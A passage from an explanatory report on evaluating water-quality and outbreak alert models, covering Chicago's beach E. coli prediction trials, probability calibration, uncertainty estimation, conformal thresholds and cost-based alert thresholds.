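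Florida State University's release reports 85% accuracy for its model of the Chattahoochee, but no false-alarm rate, live trial or comparison with persistence. The US Geological Survey already has a real-time model for the river, described in *Monitoring and real-time modeling of Escherichia coli bacteria for the Chattahoochee River*, which is a tougher benchmark than persistence. Scoring both models and persistence on the same days would show what the new model adds. The latest years would be the best test because hard surfaces grew from 24% to 28% of the study area between 2007 and 2023, which changed the way polluted water runs off.

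A model can score poorly because of its inputs rather than its design. *Turbidity and streamflow as real-time indicators of microbial risk for aquatic recreators* used more than 4,000 past samples from two Iowa sites on the Des Moines and Raccoon rivers. Turbidity and flow were so similar in clean and contaminated samples that the researchers doubt more samples or a more complex model would help there. Florida State's model uses turbidity, flow and other inputs. Testing a version with only turbidity and flow, as one more simple rule, would show whether the other inputs help.

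### Chicago's first model and its replacement

Most of these tests have been run on alerts for Chicago's Lake Michigan beaches. By 2015 the Chicago Park District had a model that predicted *E. coli* from the previous day's laboratory result and the same day's weather and water readings. The model was about 90% accurate that year, according to *Predicting E. coli concentrations using limited qPCR deployments at Chicago beaches* (Lucius, Rose and colleagues, 2018). But it predicted only 14 of about 200 contaminated beach-days (one beach on one day), a sensitivity of 7%. In 2016 its accuracy was 93% and its sensitivity was 11.9%.

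Lucius and colleagues blame the day-old laboratory result. High bacteria levels in Chicago rarely last from one day to the next, so yesterday's sample is a poor guide to today's water. Staff also took few samples at weekends (3% of the total between 2006 and 2016), which left most Mondays without a result from the day before.

Volunteers at a weekly technology meeting helped the city build new models, and the Park District tested them in the summer of 2016. Route Fifty's *Chicago's New Civic Tech Collaboration* (2016) reports that the district would score the predictions but not use them to close beaches. One of the model builders expected to catch at least twice as many cases as the city did. The project's notes, *2016 Results*, record that cloud-cover readings from a weather service had not been filling in automatically and that the analysis had dropped the affected rows. Live runs tend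 to expose faults like this that a cleaned historical file can conceal.

The next model replaced the previous day's result with same-day results from other beaches. A rapid DNA test called qPCR takes three to four hours but costs two to five times as much as a culture, so the aim was to test some beaches and predict bacteria levels at the rest. Levels along the shore often rise and fall together. For some pairs of beaches, same-day levels matched more closely than levels at either beach did from one day to the next.

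Lucius and colleagues describe the design in these steps:

1. Set aside five beaches that have long breakwaters, similar features or unusually frequent contamination. These need their own rapid tests.
2. Sort the other 15 into five groups by location, number of past exceedances and breakwater length.
3. In each group, choose the beach with the most past exceedances for rapid testing. That leaves ten beaches for the model to predict.
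4. Train a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on ten years of laboratory results.
5. Hold out one year, train on the others and score the held-out year. Repeat for each year, keeping 2016 aside for a final check.
6. Set the threshold so that the model wrongly flags 1.8% of clean beach-days. The old model had the same false-positive rate, which meant about 30 false alarms a summer.

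At that setting, the researchers forecast a sensitivity of 22%. This was probably somewhat optimistic, because they held out one year at a time, so the model that predicted 2008 had trained on data from 2009 and later. They also grouped the beaches using data up to 2016, although 2016 was supposed to be unseen. Both leaks are probably small, because the shape of the shoreline changes little from year to year.

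### The 2017 trial

The live trial ran from 26 May to 4 September 2017. That spring, the Park District had approved a $500,000 contract for rapid tests along the whole lakefront (Thornton, 2017, *The Clear Water Project*). This testing made the trial unusually informative because staff sampled the predicted beaches every day, whether or not the model had flagged them, so the researchers could count misses as well as false alarms.

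The laboratory results went online at about noon each day, and the model's predictions followed within five minutes. The Park District based its advisories on the laboratory tests, and Thornton confirms that the new method was not in use. The trial was silent in that the predictions did not affect official decisions, though anyone could read them on the city's data website.

*2017 Results*, from the same project notes, gives the outcome for 14 of the 15 predicted beaches. The Park District did not test the fifteenth that year.

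| | Model: advisory | Model: no advisory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated beach-days | 9 | 71 | 80 |
| Clean beach-days | 24 | 1,186 | 1,210 |

The new model's sensitivity was 11.2%, half the forecast. That was about three times the old model's average of 3.4% at the same beaches, but the new model still missed about nine in ten contaminated days. Its PPV was 27%, up from about 17%, and it raised fewer than two false alarms a week across all 14 beaches. Its AUC was 0.75, compared with about 0.65 for the old model, which shows that a model can have a respectable AUC and still miss most contaminated days at its chosen threshold. Its overall accuracy was 92.6%, lower than the 93.8% it would have achieved by never issuing an advisory.

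The trial did not test the model behind the 22% forecast, so the gap between 22% and 11.2% is not clear evidence that the model did well on past data and badly on new data. Rapid-test records for training existed only for 2015 and 2016, and the pilot had to use Calumet, Rainbow, South Shore, 63rd Street and Montrose as its inputs. The full design sets aside four of those five beaches as unlike the rest. The pilot also predicted *E. coli*, while the 2017 tests measured enterococci, a different group of bacteria. Lucius and colleagues report no live trial of the full design, so its 22% remains a result on past data.

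Chance could also account for part of the gap. Nine detections out of 80 give a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 20%, whose upper end is just below the forecast. The real uncertainty is wider, because contamination tends to occur at neighbouring beaches at the same time, a pattern the model was built on. The improvement over the old model also rests on few events: nine detections in one summer, compared with five in the previous two.

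The trial showed that the model did worse with added inputs for rain, sunlight, wind and lake level, which past data might not have revealed. That version had a sensitivity of 6% and a PPV of 12.5%. Lucius and colleagues argue that same-day bacteria levels at other beaches already reflect the weather. Their extra inputs did not include waves, which mattered most in the 2026 study of Chicago's beaches.

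### The advisories that don't add up

Lucius and colleagues also write that the new method produced 90 correct advisories and 71 incorrect ones in 2017. Those counts give a PPV of 56%, which doesn't match the 27% they report elsewhere in the paper. *2017 Results* shows that only nine of the 90 correct advisories came from the model. The 90 also include advisories from the rapid tests at the five input beaches, which would have gone out alongside the predictions.

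The 71 appear to be missed days. The table above contains 71 misses and only 24 false alarms. The figures for earlier years follow the same pattern. The project notes list 16 correct and 119 "incorrect" advisories for the old model in 2016, and 16 out of 135 is 11.9%, exactly its reported sensitivity. (The paper gives 12 and 184 for that year.)

Read this way, the numbers show that most of the benefit came from testing the city's dirtiest beaches quickly, though the paper doesn't make this comparison. Of the 161 contaminated beach-days, rapid tests at these five beaches would have caught 81, or 50%, without the model. Adding the model would have raised that to 90, or 56%, but would also have produced 24 false alarms.

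The publicity gave a different impression. The City of Chicago's *Water quality advisories issued with 3 times more accuracy than previous model* compares 69 contaminated beach-days caught by mid-summer 2017 with a typical 9 for the old model. The page explains that the 69 depended on "selective rapid testing", but Thornton's article says the method predicted all 69 "on its own". For someone deciding whether to buy the model, the fair baseline is the same five rapid tests without the model.

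### What Chicago does now

Chicago chose to test the water at its beaches instead of predicting its quality. Chicago Park District's *Beaches* says staff take samples seven days a week in season, between sunrise and 8.30 am. The rapid test takes three to four hours, and the district posts results by 1.30 pm. If a sample exceeds the federal limit for enterococci, a yellow flag goes up and swimmers may enter the water with caution. The City of Chicago's *Beach Lab Data*, updated in October 2026, says the district used cultures and prediction models historically. The City of Chicago's *Beach E. coli Predictions* lists predictions from the newer modelling approach, which it still describes as experimental.

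That was a reasonable outcome for the trial, because the city could afford the tests and the model missed most of the contamination they found. A city that could pay for only five or ten rapid tests a day might have decided differently, but it would have had to accept missing most contaminated days at the beaches it didn't test.

Under the present system, lifeguards still start at 11 am, up to two and a half hours before the day's water results appear. The 2017 model could not have given a warning by then, because it needed the same morning's tests and produced its predictions at noon. A model based on waves and weather could run at dawn. The 2026 study of Chicago's beaches proposes using its own model in a similar way, as an early warning alongside laboratory tests, and describes the model's accuracy and sensitivity as moderate.

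### Limited use

After a good silent trial, an agency can let alerts influence a few decisions while its existing checks continue. Windsor-Essex County Health Unit's *Weekly Testing Results Now Available; Predictive Beach Conditions Also Posted* (2026) describes such an arrangement in Ontario, where inspectors sample seven beaches once a week and the health unit posts a model's estimates for the days in between. If the model is poor, the public still has the weekly results.

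An agency would learn slowly from such an arrangement. Sampling seven beaches weekly for a 15-week summer would give 105 samples. If one in ten were over the limit, the agency would have about ten events for judging the model's sensitivity, fewer than the 20 in the outbreak example. Chicago recorded 80 such events in one summer because it tested daily.

Limited use can reveal problems that a silent trial can't, because people respond to the alerts. Comparing predictions with samples would not have revealed that the Takapuna surf club treated a red indicator as an order. But people's responses also make the results harder to interpret. For example, a warning may prevent the outbreak that would have confirmed it. The agency therefore needs to complete its silent trial first, and to decide before limited use begins how many misses or false alarms would end it.

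### Comparing a trial with published averages

The pooled PPV of 36% in Zhang's review gives an agency little help in judging whether its own results are typical, because the 95% interval runs from 14% to 66%. The review also reports that I², the share of the variation between studies that chance doesn't explain, is 100%, so the systems differ too much to have a common PPV.

The average comes from fewer than ten estimates and depends heavily on the method and on individual studies. Zhang used a random-effects model, which allows each system to have its own true PPV. A fixed-effect model, which assumes all systems share one PPV and gives the largest data sets the most weight, produced 87%. The random-effects average falls to 26% without Yemen's 2017 results, which rested on lenient verification, and rises to 43% without Sierra Leone's Ebola reports.

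Some of those estimates may not be PPVs. The PPV analysis includes a system for asylum seekers in Austria, but the review's table lists that system's 6.4% as an "alert rate", which normally means how often a system raises alerts, whether right or wrong. The analysis also includes a very low figure for influenza surveillance, which closely matches the 7.4% listed in the table as a "positive rate for influenza" in Ghana.

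Zhang's pooled detection rate is higher, at 91% of outbreaks (interval 73% to 97%). It also varies by hazard, from about 30% for Ebola to 97% for international health threats. An agency would learn more by comparing its trial with a single system that monitors the same disease, uses similar data and verifies alerts in the same way.

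## Calibrating probabilities and measuring model uncertainty

Many alert systems attach a probability to each prediction. An office with ten alerts and two samplers could use the probabilities to decide where to go first. A beach manager might close the water at 80% but only post a notice at 30%. Both uses depend on *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the beach-days it rates at 30% are contaminated.

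Accuracy and AUC don't measure calibration. Halving all of a model's probabilities would leave its AUC unchanged, because AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimates the chance of a bloom of cyanobacteria (blue-green algae, some of them toxic) in the coming week for more than 2,000 lakes. EPA's *HAB Forecasts* (HAB stands for "harmful algal bloom") reports that the predictions are 90% accurate overall, but that figure doesn't show whether blooms follow 70% of the forecasts that give a 70% chance.

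### Reliability diagrams and the Brier score

Evaluators can check calibration with a *reliability diagram*. They sort past predictions into groups by predicted probability, then plot the share of each group's cases that were real events against the group's average prediction. The points of a well-calibrated model lie along the diagonal. A point below it means the model predicted more events in that group than occurred.

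The *Brier score* summarizes the comparison in one number. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes, with an event counted as 1 and a non-event as 0. A prediction of 0.9 contributes 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, and a model that always predicted 0.5 would score 0.25.

Both measures can look good while a model's few high-risk predictions are badly wrong. These invented results cover 10,000 site-days, of which 1% were contaminated:

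| Predicted chance | Site-days | Contaminated days predicted | Contaminated days observed | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 9,500 | 38 | 38 | 0.4% |
| 8% | 450 | 36 | 36 | 8% |
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 26 | 52% |

The model is well calibrated on 99.5% of site-days. But when it predicts a 90% chance of contamination, the water is contaminated only about half the time. If an authority closed beaches on those days, 24 of the closures would be unnecessary, instead of the five it expected.

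The Brier score here is 0.0091, compared with 0.0099 for a model that gives every site-day the same 1% chance. Both are close to the perfect score of 0 because contamination is rare. Correcting the 90% predictions to 52% would improve the score only to 0.0083, since those predictions make up one in 200.

A reliability diagram can also hide the error. If the evaluators split the predictions into ten groups of equal size, the top group contains the 50 bad predictions and 950 others. Its average prediction is 8.3% and its observed rate is 6.4%, so its point lies close to the diagonal.

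Plotting the 50 predictions separately reveals the problem, but a real test may have too few such predictions to show it. With 26 contaminated days out of 50, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 37% to 66%, which rules out 90%. With three out of five, the interval would run from 15% to 95%, so a true rate of 90% would remain possible. Evaluators should therefore show how many cases each group contains and report the predictions above the alert threshold separately.

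### Recalibrating a model

Developers can often repair poor calibration without retraining the model. They take past cases not used in training, compare the model's scores with what happened, and fit a curve that converts each score into a better probability.

*Platt scaling* uses an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*as* + *b*))

Here *s* is the model's score, usually expressed as log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of an event divided by the chance of no event). A value of *a* below 1 pulls overconfident predictions towards the middle, and *b* raises or lowers all of them. Developers estimate only two numbers, so they can manage with fairly few events. But the curve can't correct every kind of error. In the example above, it couldn't lower the 90% predictions to 52% without making the accurate ones worse.

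*Isotonic regression* requires only that the probability never fall as the score rises. Starting from the lowest scores, it merges neighbouring groups whenever the higher-scoring one had a lower event rate. Four equal groups with event rates of 2%, 6%, 4% and 30% would become 2%, 5%, 5% and 30%. It could fix the example above but is risky when events are few. If the three highest-scoring past cases all happened to be outbreaks, it would give a probability of 100% to any future case that scored as high.

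Neither method makes a model better at distinguishing events from non-events, because neither moves a lower-scoring case above a higher-scoring one. Recalibrating Chicago's 2017 beach model might have improved its probabilities, but would not have helped it detect the contaminated days it had ranked among the clean ones.

Epidemic forecasts often need recalibration. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics* (2021) attributes their poor calibration to a young field with little training data, and reports that recalibration improved a wide variety of influenza forecasts. A model may also need refitting when its reference standard changes. The US ocean and weather agency, NOAA (2026), refitted its early-season models of Lake Erie's algal blooms after updating the satellite record of past blooms.

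### Correcting for a changed base rate

Recalibration needs local cases with known outcomes. An agency without them can still correct one frequent cause of inflated scores if it knows roughly how common events are. Developers often train a model on equal numbers of events and non-events because a random sample would contain few events. The model then produces probabilities as if half of all cases were events.

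In a training set with equal numbers of events and non-events, a well-calibrated score of 0.9 means nine events for every non-event. If only 1% of real cases are events, non-events are 99 times as common as events, so the same score means nine events for every 99 non-events. The real probability is then 9 in 108, or about 8%.

The general rule works with odds, meaning the chance of an event divided by the chance of no event:

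new odds = old odds × (real base-rate odds ÷ training base-rate odds)

A score of 0.9 is odds of 9. The base-rate odds are 1/99 in the field and 1 in training, so the new odds are 9 × 1/99, or 1/11. That is a probability of 1/12, or 8.3%. Other scores from the same model would change as follows:

| Score from half-positive training data | Real probability at a 1% base rate | Real probability at a 0.1% base rate |
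|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 50% |

The correction subtracts the same amount from the log-odds of every score. It is equivalent to Platt scaling with *a* fixed at 1 and *b* calculated from the two base rates.

The correction assumes that events and non-events each produce the same spread of scores as in training. This assumption fails if the developers chose mostly dry days as their clean examples, because clean days after rain will score higher than the clean days in training. The agency also needs a good estimate of the real base rate. If 2% of cases were events instead of 1%, a score of 0.9 would mean about a 16% chance of an event. An agency that has tested only flagged cases may not know which base rate is right.

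### Chance in the hazard and gaps in the data

A model can predict the same 30% chance of contamination at two beaches for different reasons. At a beach with a long sampling record, it may have trained on hundreds of days like today, with contaminated water on 30% of them. At a new beach, it may predict 30% because it has almost no relevant data. Statisticians call uncertainty *aleatoric* when it comes from chance in the hazard or from causes the inputs don't capture, and *epistemic* when it comes from scarce or unfamiliar data, so more data would reduce it.

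| Method | What it measures | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | How much the prediction varies between models | Models trained on the same data can share a blind spot |
| Bayesian model | Uncertainty about the model's parameters, as well as chance | The assumed form of the model may be wrong |
| Quantile regression | The spread of outcomes under similar past conditions | It gives no warning of unfamiliar conditions |
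| Out-of-distribution check | How unlike the training data the new inputs are | The hazard can change while the inputs look normal |

An *ensemble* is a set of models trained on different samples of the data or with different settings. Suppose that five models put the chance of contamination at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. Their average is 30%, the same as if all five had agreed on 30%, but their disagreement shows that the data don't settle the matter. For a yes-or-no event, the total variance splits exactly into chance and disagreement:

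*P*(1 − *P*) = average of *p*(1 − *p*) + variance of *p*

Here *p* is each model's prediction and *P* is their average. For the five models, 0.21 = 0.19 + 0.02. If all five had predicted 30%, the disagreement would be zero and chance would account for the full 0.21.

Agreement between models is weak evidence if they all learned from the same incomplete records. Ensembles can also understate the range of possible outcomes. Evaluators judge ensembles of weather forecasts by their *coverage*, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated range. Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, found that the coverage of leading AI weather models can be poor, especially for extreme events. This matters for beach alerts, which often depend on forecasts of heavy rain. In *Optimization-based Online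 Conformal Prediction for Multi-step Forecasting* (2025), regions fitted to a set of cyclone forecasts contained 61% of outcomes instead of the intended 90%.

A *Bayesian model* starts with a range of plausible values for each of its parameters and narrows them as data arrive. Its predictions account for all the values still plausible, so they are usually less certain where data are scarce. But the calculation assumes that the model's form is correct. If a model assumes that bacteria levels rise steadily with rainfall, its estimate of the slope can become very precise even though levels actually jump suddenly when sewers overflow.

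*Quantile regression* trains a model to predict a chosen percentile instead of an average. For the 95th percentile, developers penalise an underestimate 19 times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size, so the model tends towards a value that only about 5% of outcomes exceed. A second model for the 5th percentile gives the lower end of a 90% range. The range can be narrow and wrong in conditions that the training data didn't include.

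*Out-of-distribution checks* compare today's inputs with the training data and might flag, for example, a rainfall total higher than any on record. They detect unfamiliar inputs, which don't always lead to wrong predictions. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, followed models for eight supply-chain tasks through the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Standard checks detected a change in the data for every task, but coverage fell by only 0.1 percentage points on one and by 77.1 on another. The size of the detected change was almost unrelated to the size of the fall. These checks can also miss a real hazard, such as a treatment plant's failure on a dry day.

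### Algal-bloom forecasts from 2026

In 2026, several groups published bloom forecasts with ranges or probabilities, but they gave much more evidence about the accuracy of the central forecast than about how often the ranges contained the observed values.

Qamar, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Water Quality Monitoring Using Multi-Temporal Sentinel-2 Data*, used quantile regression to forecast cyanobacteria in Lake Okeechobee, Florida. They trained one model on 11,655 samples from across the United States to estimate cell density from satellite images. A second model used 235 data points from the lake to forecast density 10 and 20 days ahead, with a 90% range for each forecast. They acknowledge that these ranges leave out the uncertainty in the satellite estimates, so errors may sometimes exceed them. They don't report how often outcomes fell within the ranges.

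The forecasts are logarithms of cell density, so the average error of 2.9% at 10 days understates the error in the cell count. At the study's threshold for a moderate bloom, which is 10.0 on the log scale or about 20,000 cells per millilitre, a 2.9% error changes the cell count by about a third. The 20-day forecasts explained none of the variation in density, so they did no better than predicting the average every time.

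The risk ratings also conflict with the study's rules. The two forecasts for August 2025 were 6.9 and 7.4, equivalent to fewer than 2,000 cells per millilitre. Under the rules, a forecast that low is medium risk only if the bloom probability is at least 70%. The paper reports probabilities below 70% for both forecasts, so they should have been rated low risk. It rates them as medium risk instead, and its system recommended more monitoring.

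BloomNet, a model of Datong Lake in China, forecasts the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of algal density up to 72 hours ahead. TranSpread's *BloomNet turns lake data into early algal bloom warnings* (2026) reports an average error of 25.7% at 24 hours and 34.6% at 72 hours. Using the 90th percentile instead of the median caught more blooms but raised more false alarms, and the developers propose using all three percentiles to set warning levels. If the percentiles are well calibrated, 80% of outcomes should fall between the 10th and the 90th, but the release doesn't report what share did. The data came from one monitoring station, and the developers say the model needs retraining and validation before anyone uses it elsewhere.

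Authorities usually need to know the probability that algae will exceed a limit, and some Bayesian models estimate this directly. *Probabilistic prediction of chlorophyll-a in a highly regulated river* (Li and Zhang, 2026) describes a Bayesian neural network for China's Han River that forecasts chlorophyll, a green pigment used to measure algae, one to seven days ahead. The network also estimates the probability of a bloom, which is meant to reduce missed blooms when the forecast is close to the alert threshold. Li and Zhang call the forecasts reliable, but their conference abstract gives no calibration results.

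Seasonal forecasts are harder to check because each year supplies only one outcome. In *2026 Western Lake Erie Harmful Algal Bloom (HAB) Forecast*, Scavia, Wang and Obenour (2026) used a Bayesian model of phosphorus and lake temperature to predict a bloom of 4.56 on a satellite index, with a 95% range of 0.59 to 11.92. They describe the forecast as "significantly lower" than the 2000–2025 average of 8.61, but that average is well inside the range, so their model did not rule out an above-average bloom.

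NOAA's *2025 Lake Erie Harmful Algal Bloom Seasonal Assessment* gives the previous year's bloom a severity of 2.4 on a different scale, within the forecast range of 2 to 4. One success is weak evidence of calibration, since a range with 50% coverage would contain the outcome in about half of years. A 95% range should miss about once in 20 years, so checking it properly would take decades.

### Setting an alert threshold from past events

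*Conformal prediction* uses a model's past errors to set a range or threshold with a stated error rate. It doesn't require the model's form to be right or its scores to be calibrated. For an alert system, the procedure is:

1. Collect *n* past events that played no part in training the model.
2. Sort them by the score that the model gives each one, from lowest to highest.
3. Choose a whole number *k* and set the threshold at the *k*-th lowest score.
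4. Raise an alert whenever a new case scores at or above the threshold.

The expected miss rate is then *k*/(*n* + 1). If the next event is of the same kind as the past ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places when added to the sorted list. The system misses the event only if its score is below the *k*-th lowest past score, and so takes one of the *k* lowest places. The chance of that is *k* out of *n* + 1, or slightly less if some scores are tied.

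With 39 past outbreaks, an agency that set the threshold at the second-lowest score would have an expected miss rate of 2/40, or 5%. With 19, it would have to use the lowest score to get the same rate (1/20). With 18, even the lowest score gives 1/19, or 5.3%. An agency therefore needs at least 19 past outbreaks to achieve a 5% rate, and at least 99 to achieve 1%.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, prove a more general result that covers any bounded error that can only shrink as a system becomes more cautious. For missed events, their rule is to choose the highest threshold at which

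(past events missed + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ target miss rate

The extra 1 counts the next event as a miss, which compensates for the small sample. The researchers tested the method on images of gut polyps, aiming to miss 10% of each polyp's area on average. They used 1,000 images to set the threshold and 781 to check it. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average miss rate was 9.87%.

The correction matters little when there are many past cases. *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (2024) notes that the method often gives almost the same threshold as ordinary tuning once the sample is moderately large. When there are too few events for the target, the method remains safe but is unhelpful. *Extreme conformal prediction* shows that standard conformal ranges become infinite at the highest confidence levels, and the equivalent for an alert system is to raise an alert for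 every case.

The stated miss rate is also an average over all the sets of past events an agency might have collected, so the threshold it sets from its own events can have a higher miss rate. With 19 independent events and the threshold at the lowest score, the true miss rate has about a one-in-seven chance of being above 10%. With 199 events and the threshold at the tenth-lowest score, the expected miss rate is still 5%, but the chance of a true miss rate above 10% is below 1%.

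A system could meet the overall miss rate and still miss every outbreak of one rare disease. To support a 5% miss rate for that disease, the agency would need 19 past outbreaks. The past events must also include some that the model scored low. If staff confirmed only flagged cases, those events will be missing and the threshold will be too high.

The method does not limit false alarms. One past outbreak with a very low score can lower the threshold so far that staff get more alerts than they can check. The agency therefore still has to weigh the harm from missed outbreaks against the harm from false alarms.

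### When past events are a poor guide

The *k*/(*n* + 1) formula requires past and future events to be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their order would make no statistical difference. Seasons break this condition if an agency sets its threshold using summer food poisoning data and then applies it to winter norovirus. Drift breaks it when a new variant causes different symptoms or a hospital changes how it records them. Moving a model to a new setting can also break it. *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings* notes that standard conformal prediction requires the old and new data to come from the same distribution. As with confidence intervals, beach-days contaminated by the same storm provide less information than the same number of independent beach-days.

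Lee trained supply-chain models on data from before February 2020 and used the next six months to set conformal ranges with 90% coverage. After July 2020, coverage fell by more than 70 percentage points on three of the eight tasks. On those three, a single input accounted for about half of the model's reliance on its inputs. Lee proposes checking for such dependence before deployment. The check gave two false warnings among the eight tasks and worked poorly for some other types of model, but the idea is easy to apply to a beach model that relies on one rain gauge.

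Adaptive versions of the method adjust the range as outcomes arrive. Gibbs and Candès proposed a widely used version in 2021, which updates the error rate after each prediction:

next rate = current rate + *γ* × (target rate − error)

The error is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside, and *γ* is a small number that controls the speed of adjustment. With a target of 10%, each miss lowers the rate by 0.9*γ*, which widens the next range, and each success raises it by 0.1*γ*, which narrows it. Nine successes offset one miss, so over time about 10% of outcomes fall outside the range, even if the data drift.

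The long-run average can hide several bad weeks after a sudden change. The method also needs outcomes to learn from, and official outbreak labels can arrive months late, as Zacher and Czogiel found in Germany. Lee reports that adaptive ranges recovered their coverage under severe drift but became much less informative. A range that includes nearly every possible outcome gives an authority little reason to act.

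Another approach gives more weight to past cases that resemble the present one. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) adds this weighting to the method for controlling misses. An agency could count last winter's outbreaks more heavily than last summer's when setting a winter threshold, although it would then have fewer events to rely on.

Conformal ranges have performed fairly well on health data when outcomes arrive quickly:

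- *Predicting Emergency Department Patient Arrivals at Hospitals Using Machine Learning Techniques* used the last 14 days of training data to set ranges for patient arrivals. The 90% range covered 91.4% of outcomes and was 15.5 patients wide on average.
- *Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* (2026) estimated how many people each infected person goes on to infect. In simulated influenza data, a standard 95% range covered only 51% of true values. A conformal version came within four percentage points of its stated coverage, averaged over six levels.
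- *AdaptiveConformal* (2023) tested adaptive methods on one-week-ahead forecasts of influenza-like illness in the United States. Coverage was always within 10 percentage points of the target. That is a loose standard, since a 90% range could pass it with coverage just above 80%.

These results concern ordinary counts, which are observed every day or week. There are far fewer outbreaks to calibrate an alert against, and nobody may ever confirm the ones it missed.

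### Satellite chlorophyll in two UK lakes

In 2025, Siebers, Werther and colleagues applied conformal methods to satellite estimates of chlorophyll in Esthwaite Water, England, and Loch Leven, Scotland (*Improving algal bloom modelling in eutrophic lakes*). They compared the estimates with water samples taken every two weeks from 2016, holding out one year at a time. With the best correction for atmospheric haze, only 37 satellite images of Esthwaite Water and 47 of Loch Leven fell within three days of a sample. For the other images, they approximated the true value from samples taken at a similar time of year.

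The researchers built ranges from the 5th and 95th percentiles of past errors, which would normally be meant to cover 90% of values. The ranges covered 75.6% of values at Esthwaite Water and 81.0% at Loch Leven. Even these figures overstate the method's performance, because the researchers widened or narrowed each range according to the error of the estimate being tested, which they could calculate only with a measured or approximated value for the same date. An agency with a new image but no sample could not produce the same range.

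Siebers and colleagues also rejected estimates whose errors exceeded the 90th percentile of past errors. If new errors had resembled old ones, they would have rejected about 10% of estimates, but they report rejecting about 29%. The held-out years may have differed from the others, or the approximated values may have added errors. Rejecting these estimates necessarily reduced the typical error at both lakes, because the filter removes the largest errors.

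The researchers also used the filtered estimates to tune a separate model of each lake, which provides better evidence. They tuned it on even years and tested it on odd ones. According to the abstract, forecasts improved by 50% at Loch Leven and 13% at Esthwaite Water, while tuning with unfiltered estimates increased errors by 32% on average. The filter therefore seems useful for cleaning historical data, but staff can't use it to judge how far to trust today's image.

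The lake model matched 36% of observed blooms at Loch Leven and 50% at Esthwaite Water when it was tuned on water samples alone. The best versions that used satellite data matched 80% and 63.6%, respectively. These percentages measure sensitivity, and Siebers and colleagues do not report a corresponding count of false alarms. Every version overestimated the peaks, by 50 to 75 milligrams of chlorophyll per cubic metre at Loch Leven, where the bloom threshold was 25. A model that overestimates peaks this much will catch more blooms, but it may also predict blooms that never happen.

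## Setting the alert threshold and limiting the number of alerts

A conformal threshold limits the share of events that a system misses, regardless of how much harm those misses do. An authority with calibrated probabilities can instead set its threshold by weighing the harm of a miss against the harm of a false alarm. That threshold may produce more alerts than its staff can read.

### The cost rule

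Suppose a model gives a beach a probability *p* of contamination, and the manager must close it or leave it open without testing the water first. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss, each measured against the right decision for that day. Closing the beach is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. Leaving it open is a mistake with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *pM*. Closing is the cheaper choice when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to:

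*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, then *F* = 1, *M* = 19 and the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. The manager should close the beach at a 6% chance of contamination, even though the water will be clean on 94% of such days. The sign should say that the closure is a precaution. Standard learning methods in effect use a threshold of 50%, as Elkan (2001) notes in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. That threshold is right only if the two mistakes are equally bad.

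Measuring each cost against the right decision matters because a closure costs something even when it is correct. Suppose a closure costs 1 unit on any day, and an open beach with contaminated water causes 20 units of illness. Closing the beach on a contaminated day still costs 1, so *M*, the extra cost of leaving it open, is 19, not 20. Using 20 would barely change the threshold here. But if a closure cost 10 units, *F* and *M* would both be 10 and the threshold would be 50%, whereas using 20 for *M* would give 33%. Elkan found a similar error in the cost table of a published dataset on bank loans, which measured lost profits and lost principal from different baselines.

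The example also assumes that closing the beach prevents all the illness. If it prevented only half, a closure would save 10 units instead of 20, and the threshold would double to 10%. The effectiveness of the response also matters in *Signalling disease outbreaks*, which modelled a dengue warning system in Brazil that caught 57% of outbreaks. The system would be very cost-effective in 25 of 27 states if the response prevented 70% of outbreaks, but only eight states would benefit if the response prevented 30%.

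### When people disagree about the costs

A hotel owner who thinks a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm would want a threshold of 20%, while a parent who thinks it is 99 times as bad would want 1%. Research doesn't always narrow the range. *Economic and health risk trade-offs of swim closures* (Rabinovici, Bernknopf and colleagues, 2004) estimated that a typical closure of a Lake Michigan beach cost would-be swimmers a net $1,274 to $37,030 a day, depending on the value placed on swimming and avoiding illness. The upper figure is 29 times the lower. If *F* alone varied that much, a threshold of 5% could become 60%.

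The same study found that days when swimming was allowed despite high bacteria levels were common but did relatively little economic harm. Even a perfect closure policy would have avoided only about 42% of the predicted illnesses. Given these results, swimmers might reasonably want a higher threshold than a health department would choose.

Some systems take the threshold from past data, which avoids having to agree on the costs of misses and false alarms. A prototype dengue warning system for Brazil used the thresholds that had best separated its risk categories in earlier years. Recife was rated high risk because its probability of 19% was above the 18% threshold. Under the cost rule, 18% would be right if a miss cost about 4.6 times as much as a false alarm, but the threshold was not based on such a comparison. *Evaluating probabilistic dengue risk forecasts from a prototype early warning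 system* recommends that health services work out the costs and set the thresholds from them.

The rule also fails if the probabilities are poorly calibrated. Kerr, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves*, give the example of a model that doubles every risk, used with a threshold of 6%. Patients with a stated risk between 6% and 12% are treated, although their real risk is between 3% and 6% and they would be better off without treatment. Naive Bayes, which Lake and colleagues recommended for England's alarms, is prone to poor calibration. Elkan observes that it usually ranks cases correctly but gives probabilities too close to 0 or 1, and he advises finding by experiment which score corresponds to the intended probability.

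### Comparing systems with decision curves

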